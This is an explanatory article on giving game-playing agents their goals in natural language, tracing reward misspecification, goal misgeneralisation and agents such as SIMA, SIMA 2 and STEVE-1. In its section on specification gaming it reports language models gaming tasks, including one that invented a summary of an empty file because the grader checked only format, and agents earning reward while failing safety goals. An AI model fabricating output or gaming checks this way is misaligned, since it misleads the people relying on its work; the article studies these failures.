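# Natural-language instructions as a way to give game-playing agents their goals

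## What does it mean to give a game agent its goal in words, and what was wrong with scores?

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game and chooses what to do next. For a long time, researchers gave each agent a single goal, usually to win or to score as many points as possible. They can instead state the goal in ordinary language, such as "collect wood", and give the same agent a new goal with a new sentence. Google DeepMind's SIMA (2024) and its successor SIMA 2 (2025), which act in many 3D games, are the best-documented agents of this kind. Researchers built such agents partly because the older way of setting goals had caused two problems.

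### Policies and rewards

At each moment an agent receives an observation, such as the image on the screen, and picks an action, such as a key press. The rule it uses to pick is called its policy. Researchers write a policy as π(a|o), the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes o. Some write π(a|s), where s is the complete state of the game, but o is a better fit for an agent that sees only the screen, because it never receives the complete state. In today's agents the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the numbers inside it.

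In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, receiving a number called the reward for what it does. Training pushes its policy towards behaviour that earns the largest total reward over time, usually discounted so that a point now counts for more than a point later. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Someone has to write that reward by hand. A video game already has a score, which is one reason games became so popular for testing learning methods.

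The reward specifies the goal and shapes the network during training. The policy π(a|o) takes only the observation o as input, so there is no way to give the trained agent a different goal without changing the reward and training it further.

A language-conditioned policy has such an input. Researchers write it π(a|o,g), where g is the instruction, so the same screen can lead to different actions depending on what someone has asked for. The idea of feeding the goal to the policy did not begin with language. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes an earlier set-up in which every goal g has its own reward function, and the policy receives the goal along with the state of the world at every step. The goal there could be anything a network can read, such as a target position. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DAIL*, give the version for language. Their reward depends on the state s,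 the action a and the instruction, and training looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g)

over the instructions the agent may receive, where t counts the time steps and γ is the discount. Their definition assumes that each instruction picks out exactly one task. Ordinary speech does not work like that, and the same paper points out that people word one task in many ways and use overlapping words for different tasks.

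An agent can also learn π(a|o,g) without reward, by copying what people did after hearing an instruction. SIMA learned mainly this way. The notation is the same however the policy was learned, because it describes only the policy's inputs and outputs.

### A boat that circled for points

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "specification" to mean telling a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. Misspecification is a gap between the goal the designers wrote down and the goal they meant.

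The best-known case in a game comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

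*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of the term: behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It blames the boat's behaviour on the reward, not on the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. It describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a hard task easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour scores highest overall, and it did here because the targets in the lagoon kept coming back, so the boat never had to leave.

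Krakovna and colleagues point out that the circling boat is a good result if the game's only purpose is to test learning algorithms, because the agent found a clever way to raise the score. They also note that a slight misspecification can do more harm as algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may never find the lagoon and so ends up closer to what the designers intended.

In its post, OpenAI proposed several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations, using human feedback on the agent's attempts, and training on many similar games so that the agent could infer a "common sense" reward. SIMA's later training on recordings of people playing many games resembles parts of that list, although SIMA doesn't infer a reward from the games.

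### An agent that ran past the coin

The boat's reward was wrong, but an agent can also go wrong when its reward is correct. The standard example is CoinRun, another simple game, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and tries to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin gives reward, so the goal seems unambiguous.

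Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the designers wrote the intended objective, R, and the one the agent's behaviour appears to serve the behavioural objective, R′. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent acts capably in a new setting but earns little reward there because it appears to pursue an R′ different from R.

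The agent could have been heading right, or it could have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and went straight through every time.

A success rate alone would have hidden much of this by making the agent look partly successful. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did better because it had probably learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It picked up coins that happened to lie on its way.

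Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same point formally. The risk that an agent learns a rival goal is greatest when almost none of the training levels distinguish that goal from the true one, but almost all of the levels it meets after training do. This roughly describes the original CoinRun experiment. However, a designer can only add the right levels after thinking of the rival goal, and a large 3D game may have a great many of them.

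An agent's reward shows which of the two faults is present. The boat scored highly on the reward its designers had given it, while the CoinRun agent scored poorly on its own reward once the coin had moved. This distinction depends on what counts as specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, so by their definition a set of levels with the coin always on the right is itself a faulty specification. A narrower definition, which includes only the written goal and whatever checks it, separates two problems that need different repairs.

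*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) narrows the term in a different way. It requires that the agent still have the abilities it needs for the intended goal, so an agent that simply gets stuck does not count. In one example, an agent in a small world earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agent was so clumsy at first that chopping better always earned it more. Once it became competent, it usually chopped down all the trees, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

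### Why words looked like a remedy

Attempts to direct agents with sentences are older than either of these examples. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) trace instruction-following work back to the 2000s, much of it on simple navigation or on moving objects around. They call problems "language-conditional" when language is part of the task itself, rather than a hint that helps with learning.

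The most obvious attraction is that one trained agent can serve many goals. The goal can also change during play. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on SIMA, describes tests that interrupt the agent with a second instruction to see whether it switches, which would be impossible with an agent that has one fixed reward.

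Any player can also state a goal in words without programming, including goals that a programmer would struggle to write as a reward. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". Games do not generally record whether a player has done this, so there may be no number to base a reward on.

Instructions in words also let an agent use knowledge learned from text. Luketina and colleagues note that a program trained on large amounts of text will treat "scorpion" and "spider" as similar because the two words appear in similar contexts. It may also learn that keys open doors. An agent that starts with such knowledge does not have to discover it by trial and error, and it has some chance of following an instruction it has never seen. A small experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests what happens without this help. They used arbitrary numbers as instructions, each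 standing for one of ten places on a map, and kept the amount of training data fixed. With fewer than 16 instructions, the agent usually reached the right place. As the number of instructions rose towards 512, its success dropped sharply, and doubling the size of the network did not prevent this. They present this as evidence that it is hard to tell many instructions apart. But the numbers also had nothing in common, whereas "collect wood" and "collect stone" share a verb, so practice with one can help with the other.

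Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), which describes the agent SIMA, states, "This work isn't about achieving high game scores." SIMA saw only the screen and the instruction, and received no rewards from the games.

An instruction gives an agent a goal but, unlike a reward, does not measure its progress. The SIMA Team (2025) write in *SIMA 2* that research on learning from experience had until recently "largely sidestepped" the questions of which goal an agent should pursue and how to determine its progress. Luketina and colleagues had already observed in 2019 that wider use of instructions would require an automatic way to tell whether the agent had carried them out.

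Stating a task in words does not end specification gaming either. The agents in the earlier boat and coin examples were small networks trained on one game, but today's large language models, which take their tasks in plain sentences, also game them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every frontier model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of eight settings. In one setting, a model had to summarise an article from a file that turned out to be empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified that the scoring program checked only the format, and made up a summary. Telling models not to exploit such loopholes reduced the behaviour substantially but did not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar failures in simple grid worlds described in text, where models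 earned high visible reward while failing on safety goals that the score left out. These are text tasks and not 3D games, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent like SIMA, but they make it unlikely that specification gaming came only from writing goals as numbers.

### From the wish to the verdict

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends, and calls the difference the "instruction-intention gap". His examples of excessive literalism are CoastRunners and King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted exactly as he said it. Gabriel argues that closing the gap may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture that lets people understand what a speaker implies. Even then, the person's intention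 can be mistaken.

The gap has more than one place to open. Suppose that someone playing Valheim, a survival game with a Viking theme, wants timber for a hut and tells an agent to collect wood. Five things have to go right:

1. What the person wants. They have in mind enough timber for a hut, and they would rather the agent did not take it from the house that already stands there. The plan may also be a poor one, if what they need tonight is food.
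2. What they say. "Collect wood" mentions neither the amount nor the house.
3. How the agent interprets it. The agent has to connect "wood" with trees and fallen branches. If wood always lay by the river in training, it may have learned to go to the river.
4. What the agent does. It may head for the right tree and fail to cut it down.
5. How someone judges success. For tasks like this one in Valheim, SIMA's testers used software that reads the text the game shows on screen when a player picks something up. A single log might well be enough.

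Each link can fail while the others work. In CoinRun, the interpretation failed. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded only that, but it learned a different goal and pursued it skillfully. In CoastRunners, the goal was badly stated, and the judging could not reveal this because the same score was used to set the goal and to judge the agent. When the goal is given as an instruction, something else, such as a person or a program that reads the screen, decides whether the agent reached it. This separate check can catch a badly stated goal. A judge watching the boat circle the lagoon, for example, would have failed it within a minute. But the check can also be wrong when the instruction is good.

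## How does an agent learn to connect words with actions in many games?

An agent that receives the instruction "collect wood" has to connect "wood" with certain shapes on the screen and "collect" with a series of key presses. Researchers use the term "grounding" for this learned link between words and the objects, places and actions they refer to. The first programs that followed instructions did not learn this link. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in 1972, carried out typed commands in a small simulated world and asked questions when it needed more information. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) point out that Winograd had to write the grammar and meaning of every word into the program by hand, so the program could not learn new words.

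### Learning from rewards, then from people

Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind wanted an agent to work out for itself what words meant. Their agent moved around a simulated 3D world, saw it as a small image and read a short instruction. If the instruction was "pick the pink striped ladder", the rooms might also contain an entirely pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush, so the agent had to take account of every word. In the simplest version, it started between two objects and read a single word. It earned a reward of 1 for picking the right object and −1 for the wrong one.

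The agent learned nothing from these rewards alone, even after millions of attempts. It received a reward only when it picked something up, so it got no feedback on anything it saw or did before that. The researchers therefore added prediction tasks that gave it something to learn from at every step. In one task it predicted the next image from the current image and its own action, and in another it predicted the words of the instruction from what it saw. With these additions, the agent began to learn from instructions that used 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, sizes and shades.

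Learning also became faster as the agent's vocabulary grew. An agent that already knew 20 names of shapes learned another 20 more quickly than one that knew only two, and both were faster than a beginner. The agent could also follow some instructions that combined colours and shapes in ways it had not met in training. Harder instructions, such as fetching an object from a room with a particular floor colour, had to be taught through four lessons of increasing difficulty, and the agent could learn each lesson only after mastering the one before.

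This method needs a program that can identify the correct object. Hermann and colleagues had one because they built the world themselves, and they also generated the instructions from fixed patterns. Neither is possible for the open-ended requests that people make in ordinary games.

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, got both the instructions and the feedback from people. They recorded pairs of people playing "language games" in a virtual room called the Playroom, where one person, the setter, looked around and told the other, the solver, what to do. They then trained agents for both roles by behavioural cloning, which means training an agent to predict the actions that humans took in recorded play. The trained setter could make up instructions for the trained solver to practise on. During this practice, the solver earned reward from another network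 that had learned to tell human behaviour from an agent's. The solver performed significantly better with this practice than with behavioural cloning alone.

A year later, in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2021) moved the games to the Playhouse, a larger virtual home with several rooms. This time the team relied on imitation and left reinforcement learning for later work. They expected it to be more efficient with an agent that already behaved sensibly, partly because people would be more willing to keep interacting with it. SIMA later learned by imitation too, and SIMA 2 added a stage of reinforcement learning after imitation.

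### Adding instructions to an agent that can already play

Recording people instructing each other takes a lot of time and money. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) showed how few labelled examples an agent may need if it gets most of its skill from elsewhere. It started from two existing models for Minecraft, a game in which players dig, gather and build in a world made of blocks. The first, VPT, had learned to play by predicting the keyboard and mouse actions in 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, but it did not take instructions. The second, MineCLIP, had learned from videos and their transcripts to turn a short clip or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A clip and a sentence about the same thing get similar embeddings.

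The researchers first trained VPT to accept the embedding of a clip as its goal, which required no written labels at all. They picked a random later moment in a recording, took the embedding of the 16 frames that led up to it, and treated this as the goal of whatever the player had done before. This trick is known as hindsight relabelling. They then trained a second, much smaller model to translate a sentence into the embedding of a matching clip. If y is the instruction, z the embedding of the clip and τ the play that results, the whole agent is

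p(τ|y) = p(z|y) · p(τ|z).

Only p(z|y), the model that predicts a goal embedding z from an instruction y, has to be learned from words. The team labelled about 2,000 clips by hand, totalling less than 30 minutes of play. They added 8,000 instructions written by a language model and used MineCLIP to find matching clips. The computing cost $60.

STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of the 13 early-game tasks in the team's tests. With the right instruction, it gathered 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did without one. It did much worse on tasks with several steps. When the researchers asked only for a tower or wooden planks, it almost always failed. When they asked for dirt first and then a tower, it built the tower half the time, and when they asked for logs and then planks, it made the planks 70% of the time.

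STEVE-1 was also sensitive to how instructions were worded. "Get dirt" produced 9.2 blocks of dirt on average, while "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" produced 26.7. Using a clip as the goal caused a different problem, because a clip may show details that the person doesn't care about. The researchers' clip for "build a tower" showed a tower made of logs. After enough training, the agent sometimes responded by gathering logs and building a small tower from them, although dirt would have worked just as well.

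### SIMA: one agent for many games

STEVE-1 plays only Minecraft. Abi Raad and colleagues wanted a single agent that could follow instructions in any 3D world, and they put together more than ten worlds for it. Seven are commercial games:

- Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a goat that causes havoc;
- Hydroneer, about digging for gold;
- No Man's Sky, about exploring planets by spaceship;
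- Satisfactory, about building factories;
- Teardown, about planning heists in buildings that can be destroyed;
- Valheim, the Viking survival game;
- Wobbly Life, in which the player takes jobs to earn money.

The team kept Hydroneer and Wobbly Life for testing, so the main agent did not train on them. The other worlds are research environments, including the Playhouse and a new one called the Construction Lab, where agents build things from interlocking blocks. These environments are simpler than commercial games, and researchers can read their internal state to see what an agent has done.

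SIMA sees the same screen as a human player and uses the same keyboard and mouse controls. The team therefore did not need to build a special connection to each game, and the agent could learn directly from recordings of people. This choice also made the problem harder. Commercial games do not pause while the agent computes its next action, so the team trained it to predict actions slightly ahead of the current image. Each copy of a game also needs a graphics processor, which rules out running hundreds or thousands of copies at once, as researchers often do in reinforcement learning. This makes trial and error less practical, so copying people becomes more attractive.

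Abi Raad and colleagues concentrated on instructions that take less than about 10 seconds to carry out. A player who wants timber for a hut would have to break the job into pieces, such as "go to the tree", "chop down the tree" and "pick up the log". The researchers argue that short tasks are easier to reuse, because the same one can be part of many jobs in many games.

At its simplest, behavioural cloning with instructions minimises the quantity

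L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ|oₜ,g),

where aₜ is the action the person took at time t, oₜ is what was on the screen and g is the instruction. Suppose the person pressed the forward key. If the agent gave that key a probability of 0.5, this step adds 0.69 to L. If it gave the key a probability of 0.9, the step adds only 0.11. Training adjusts the network to make the total smaller over a great many steps. The formula contains no definition of "wood" and no record of whether anyone collected any. The agent learns what the word refers to only to the extent that the word helps it predict what people did next.

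Abi Raad and colleagues found that, beyond the most basic skills, how well an agent predicted human actions in unseen recordings was at best weakly related to how well it performed tasks. This is probably because a recording always continues from what the person did, while an agent that is playing has to continue from its own mistakes, which may lead to situations that no recording shows.

SIMA's vision came partly from two models that had already been trained: SPARC, which had learned to match parts of images with text, and Phenaki, which had learned to predict video. The team trained both further on recorded gameplay. Other networks, which they trained from scratch, combined the output of these models with the instruction and a memory of earlier moments, then produced eight actions at a time. The agent also learned to predict whether it had reached its goal. When the researchers replaced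 the two vision models with one trained from scratch, performance fell substantially overall, although the difference was not statistically significant in three of the seven environments they tested.

The part of SIMA that processed instructions learned language only from the instructions in the game data. The SIMA Team later wrote that this limited the agent to the vocabulary of its annotated gameplay.

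### Instructions that come before or after the play

The recordings came from two main sources. In the first, one person played freely and added descriptions of the play afterwards. In the second, two people played as setter and solver, as in the Playroom. They shared a view of the game, and the setter could affect the game only by telling the solver what to do.

The two methods can produce the same pair of words and actions, but the SIMA Team point out an important difference in how the pair comes about. In free play, the order is

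intention → actions → words.

With a setter and a solver, it is

words → intention → actions.

Suppose someone playing Valheim walks to the river to fish and picks up a branch on the way. When they watch the recording later, they might label that stretch "collect wood". The label is true, but it does not explain the route. An agent that copies this example will learn that "collect wood" means walking to the river, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. If a setter had said "collect wood", the solver would probably have gone to the nearest tree, so the words would have determined the route. For this reason, the SIMA Team describe hindsight labels as not causally tied to what the player intended, and setter-solver data as more causally correct.

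Free play may also give an agent less reason to pay attention to instructions. People playing freely tend to do the obvious thing, such as chopping the tree in front of them. An agent can often predict this from the screen alone, so the label adds little. If a setter asks for something less obvious, such as walking past the tree, the agent needs the instruction to predict what the solver will do.

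The SIMA Team still value free play because it is varied and natural, and because one person can produce it alone. For SIMA 2 they also gave players a set task, such as "Craft a stone axe", from a saved point in the game, so the instruction again came before the play. Setter-solver data doesn't capture everything the setter wants, because it connects the words with what the solver took them to mean. If the solver stopped after one log, the agent learns to do the same, even if the setter wanted enough wood for a hut.

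The researchers chose every goal for STEVE-1's training in hindsight, from something that had already happened in the recording. This made the method very cheap. It may also partly explain why instructions often had too little effect on the agent's behavior.

### Making the instruction count for more

Lifshitz and colleagues found that, even after training with goals, STEVE-1 often failed to follow its instruction and did what VPT would have done anyway. To address this, they used classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation.

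*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) developed the technique for diffusion models, which generate images. An earlier method used a separate image classifier to push the generated image closer to what the user asked for. Ho and Salimans showed that the classifier was unnecessary by training a model to work both with and without the request, then combining its two estimates.

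In a game agent, the same idea applies to actions. For each possible action, the network produces a score called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, one raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With guidance, the network runs twice on the same screen, once with the instruction and once without it, and the agent uses

guided logit = f(o,g) + λ[f(o,g) − f(o)],

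where f(o,g) is the logit with the instruction, f(o) is the logit without it, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The part in square brackets is the difference that the instruction makes. Guidance adds more of this difference.

Suppose that the agent is standing in front of a tree, the instruction is "go to the river", and there are only two possible actions, walking and chopping. These invented numbers show what happens with λ = 1.5:

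| | Walk | Chop | Probability of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.2 | 1.4 | 23% |
| With the instruction | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |
| With guidance | 2.2 | 0.9 | 79% |

Without an instruction, the agent would usually chop, because that is what people do in front of trees. The instruction raises the logit for walking by 0.8, to 1.0, and lowers the logit for chopping by 0.2, to 1.2, so chopping is still slightly more likely. Guidance then adds another one and a half times each change, which brings walking to 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.2 and chopping to 1.2 + 1.5 × (−0.2) = 0.9. The agent now walks about four times out of five.

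For this to work, the network must be able to produce sensible logits without an instruction, so Lifshitz and colleagues randomly hid the goal 10% of the time during training. With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did with λ at zero. It did best with λ between about 5 and 7, and got worse above that.

SIMA uses the same formula. Abi Raad and colleagues tested the agent in three research environments and found that it did noticeably worse without guidance. It still did significantly better than an agent trained without instructions, so the instructions had some effect even without guidance.

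Guidance strengthens only the connections between words and actions that the agent has already learned. If the instruction did not change the logits, the part in square brackets would be zero and λ would have no effect. If the agent had wrongly learned to connect "river" with chopping, guidance would make it chop more when the instruction contained that word.

### SIMA 2: building the agent from a language model

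SIMA had to learn language from game recordings. For SIMA 2, the SIMA Team started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast member of Google's Gemini family that had already learned language. Gemini is a vision-language model, meaning a large model pretrained on text and images that takes both as input and outputs text. The team trained it further to output actions, which makes SIMA 2 a vision-language-action model.

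The agent writes its actions as text in a fixed format, and a simple program converts the text into mouse movements, mouse clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. Since the actions are text, the agent can produce them in the same stream as its reasoning and its replies to the user. Its input includes recent images of the screen and the earlier instructions, replies and reasoning.

This further training was necessary. The team put considerable effort into prompting ordinary Gemini models to do tasks from the ten training worlds, but Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. The models' extensive verbal knowledge of games did not enable them to play. After training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA in these worlds.

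In the first stage of training, which was supervised, the model learned to reproduce examples. Most of the gameplay examples came from people, through the methods already described. The team mixed them with non-game material from Gemini's original training. They found this mixture crucial for keeping the model's other abilities, such as holding a conversation, which training only on actions can destroy.

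Recordings of people playing do not include the players' thoughts. To teach SIMA 2 to reason and talk while it acts, the team created "bridge data". They selected a relatively small number of high-quality recordings, each with one instruction and the actions that carried it out, and had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue for each. Some examples show the agent correcting an error or following several instructions in a row. Others include moments when it does nothing, so that it learns to stay still once a task is done.

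Gemini Pro had to write reasoning that fitted both the player's actions and what the player could see. But it wrote the reasoning after the play was over, just as free players write their labels, so the person in the recording may have turned left for a different reason. SIMA 2 therefore learns to produce reasons that make sense of its actions, but these are not necessarily its reasons for acting.

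### Reward returns

After supervised training, the SIMA Team used reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved point in a game, an instruction, and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent earned reward if it passed this check. In the notation of the previous section, the reward r(s,a,g) now depended on the instruction, and someone had to write the success check.

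The team collected most of the tasks by placing people at random points in games and asking what they could do from there. The team found more by running the checking programs on recordings of human play. When a program detected that a player had achieved something, they created a new task by pairing that achievement with a slightly earlier moment. They removed any task that a person could not finish within the time limit. The agent also earned reward for correctly answering questions about what was on the screen.

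Some tasks added shaped rewards to make the agent easier to control and follow instructions more closely. The points for hitting targets in CoastRunners were also a shaped reward, so an agent trained this way can still earn reward without doing what was intended, as it could with a fixed score. That risk now depends on many separate checks instead of one score.

For this stage, the SIMA Team used only games the agent had already trained on. In a separate experiment, they had Gemini invent tasks and score the agent's attempts in a game new to the agent.

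### What the training cost

Training a model for one kind of work can make it worse at others. The SIMA Team compared SIMA 2 with the Gemini model it came from on three tests that have nothing to do with games. The figures show how much lower the scores were, as a percentage of the original model's score:

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
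| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative changes. If the original model had scored 80 on the mathematics test, SIMA 2 would score about 68.

SIMA 2 kept most of what Gemini could do, which is an achievement, since other groups have seen a model lose its conversational ability entirely. But it lost about 15% of its score in mathematics and almost 20% in science, and reinforcement learning doubled the loss in coding while reducing the loss in mathematics. The SIMA Team call this a minor regression and conclude that an agent can act well in 3D worlds without sacrificing its ability to reason, which is a stronger conclusion than these scores support. It is also unclear how much the losses matter to someone playing a game. A player who asks for wood does not need the agent to do competition mathematics, but may need it to plan, and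 none of the three tests measures planning in a game.

An agent can avoid some of the drawbacks of game training by leaving difficult reasoning to a model that has had no such training. The SIMA Team used Flash-Lite for SIMA 2 because an agent in a running game has to respond quickly, but they also tried pairing SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro, which is generally more capable. Every so often, Gemini Pro used recent video of the game and its own previous summary of events to write an updated summary and an instruction for SIMA 2. In one demonstration, the pair received a diagram showing how to build a campfire. Gemini Pro had to understand the diagram and keep track of the steps, and SIMA 2 carried them out.

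This automates what the STEVE-1 researchers did by hand when they asked for dirt before asking for a tower. It also means the person no longer speaks directly to the agent that acts. Gemini Pro interprets the person's request and rewords it, and SIMA 2 then interprets the new wording. If Gemini Pro leaves out part of the request, SIMA 2 never receives it.

### Playing without game-specific training

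By late 2026, researchers could also build an agent that takes its goal in words by connecting a general model, unchanged, to a game through software called a harness. The harness determines what the model sees, what it can remember and how its output turns into actions. Ordinary Gemini models scored poorly in the SIMA Team's tests, but newer models with better harnesses have done much better, although mostly in simpler games.

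*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what the model sees and remembers. Its harness stores every image the game produces, and the model can go back to any of them, enlarge part of one or read the exact colour of its pixels. The model can also keep notes in two files, one for what it has learned about the game and another for its current plans. The harness itself contains no trained model.

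The researchers tested VISTA on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzles with no stated rules or goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with first-time human players. Claude Opus 5.0 had scored 40.68 with the organisers' simple harness. With VISTA, it finished every game and scored a perfect 100, using 57.4% fewer actions than the human players.

Tests with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show where the improvement came from. It scored 47.32 when it received the games as images, and 70.05 after the researchers gave it more time, a continuous conversation and the notes. Letting it look back at earlier images raised the score to 94.10, and giving it exact pixel colours raised it to 99.00. Han and colleagues acknowledge that both models were released after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data.

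In ARC-AGI-3 the model has to discover the goal, but the same harness can take a goal in words. For GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, the researchers changed the prompt to "Pursue the supplied objective" and added the text of each task. This change required no recordings, labels or training.

A general model, however, may take several seconds to make each decision, and most games keep running in the meantime. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPILOT*, measured the effect of this delay by running VISTA with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on GameWorld. The system succeeded on 84.1% of tasks when the game paused while the model was thinking, but on only 42.9% when the game kept running.

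The AutoPILOT harness builds on VISTA and lets the model do more with each decision. The model can still send a single action. It can also write a sequence of actions, which the harness performs without checking the screen. Or it can write a controller, a short Python program that monitors the screen and plays for up to two minutes. The controller returns control to the model when it finishes or when something unexpected happens.

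In the shooting game Praxis Fighter X, for example, the model wrote a controller that found its own ship by looking for blue pixels near the bottom of the screen, and enemy shots by looking for bright magenta and red pixels. The controller moved away from any shots that came close and kept firing. The model typically took about six seconds to make a decision, but its controllers could act about every 0.4 seconds. Part of the grounding is also visible in a controller like this, because anyone can read in the code that it identifies the ship as a patch of blue, whereas SIMA's link between "ship" and the image is spread across a neural network.

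Zhao and colleagues compared the two harnesses on 120 browser games, again with GPT-6.1 Sol. When the games ran without pausing, AutoPILOT succeeded 68.6% of the time and VISTA 38.3%. In the 40 games where a player who does nothing soon loses, the rates were 62.5% and 16.7%. AutoPILOT also did better when the games paused, with 73.1% against VISTA's 56.1%, because it could carry out a whole plan from one decision.

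Much of this success came from restarts. A game restarted whenever the agent lost, as long as it had time and decisions left. In the 40 dangerous games, AutoPILOT won 11.7% of the time without a restart and 54.2% with up to 20. When it won, it had generally lost first, rewritten its controller and tried again. That works well in a short browser game, but it would not suit someone who wants help in a long Valheim session, where a mistake may destroy their house.

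The results are hard to compare with SIMA 2's because the games are simpler, the models are about a year newer, and the tasks allow many more attempts. Specially trained agents are also still much faster. Zhao and colleagues mention Lumine, a vision-language model trained to play 3D open-world games, which sends 30 actions a second.

The browser games are also a weaker test of whether an agent follows instructions. Each of Zhao and colleagues' 120 games has a single task, and the prompt describes the game, the task and the controls. In many of the games, the task is likely to be what any player would try to do anyway, such as surviving or reaching the next level, so a model that ignored the stated task and simply tried to win might often succeed. SIMA's testers could put the agent in one spot in Valheim and ask for wood, stone or raspberries, and the agent would need the instruction to know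 which to collect.

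## How far do instructions carry over to new wordings, tasks and games?

Suppose an agent has learned to chop down trees in Valheim when a player types "chop down the tree". Another player might type "fell that pine", which asks for the same thing in unfamiliar words. They might instead ask for a fence, which is a new task in the same game, or open a different game, where trees look different and another key swings the axe. An agent can handle one of these changes and fail at the others, so saying that it "generalises" means little without specifying what changed.

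A test is zero-shot when the agent has had no training on the task or game it faces. A held-out game is one that researchers leave out of training so that they can run such a test.

### New wordings

SIMA 2 inherited Gemini's knowledge of language, and the SIMA Team give several examples of instructions it could follow but SIMA, which had learned only the words in its recordings, could not. All of SIMA 2's gameplay training was in English, but it also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese. When it received emojis of an axe and a tree, it chopped down a tree. When told to "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red house.

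The tomato example suggests how the agent handles new wordings. Before moving, it wrote out its reasoning, which turned the odd description into a plain one, the red house down the street. Gemini's earlier training on text and images had taught it that ripe tomatoes are red, and the game recordings had taught it how to walk to a house. If most new wordings work this way, the agent should cope with any phrase it can translate into something it already knows how to do, but rewording would not help with an action it had never learned.

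Agents can also follow non-verbal instructions. The SIMA Team drew a tree, gave the drawing to the agent and asked it to find an object of that kind and interact with it appropriately. The agent found a tree and chopped it down.

These are demonstrations, and the SIMA Team give no success rates for them, so it is unclear whether French works as often as English or how often the emojis worked. A tester could measure this fairly easily by taking tasks that the agent completes at a known rate, rewording each one in several ways, and running every version from the same saved points. Such a test is worthwhile because the wording of a request made a large difference to how much dirt STEVE-1 collected. SIMA 2 has a much stronger language model and is probably less sensitive to wording. But a model may understand two sentences equally well in conversation and still act on them differently, because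 only one of them resembles the instructions in its gameplay training.

### New tasks in a familiar game

Some instructions are new mainly because they combine familiar steps. In one demonstration, a user told SIMA 2 to go up to the second floor, turn left into a room with a tentacle, and fetch a virtual-reality headset from the end of the hall. The agent did so and reported its progress. The SIMA Team consider the whole task far beyond what the original SIMA could have done without training on similar tasks.

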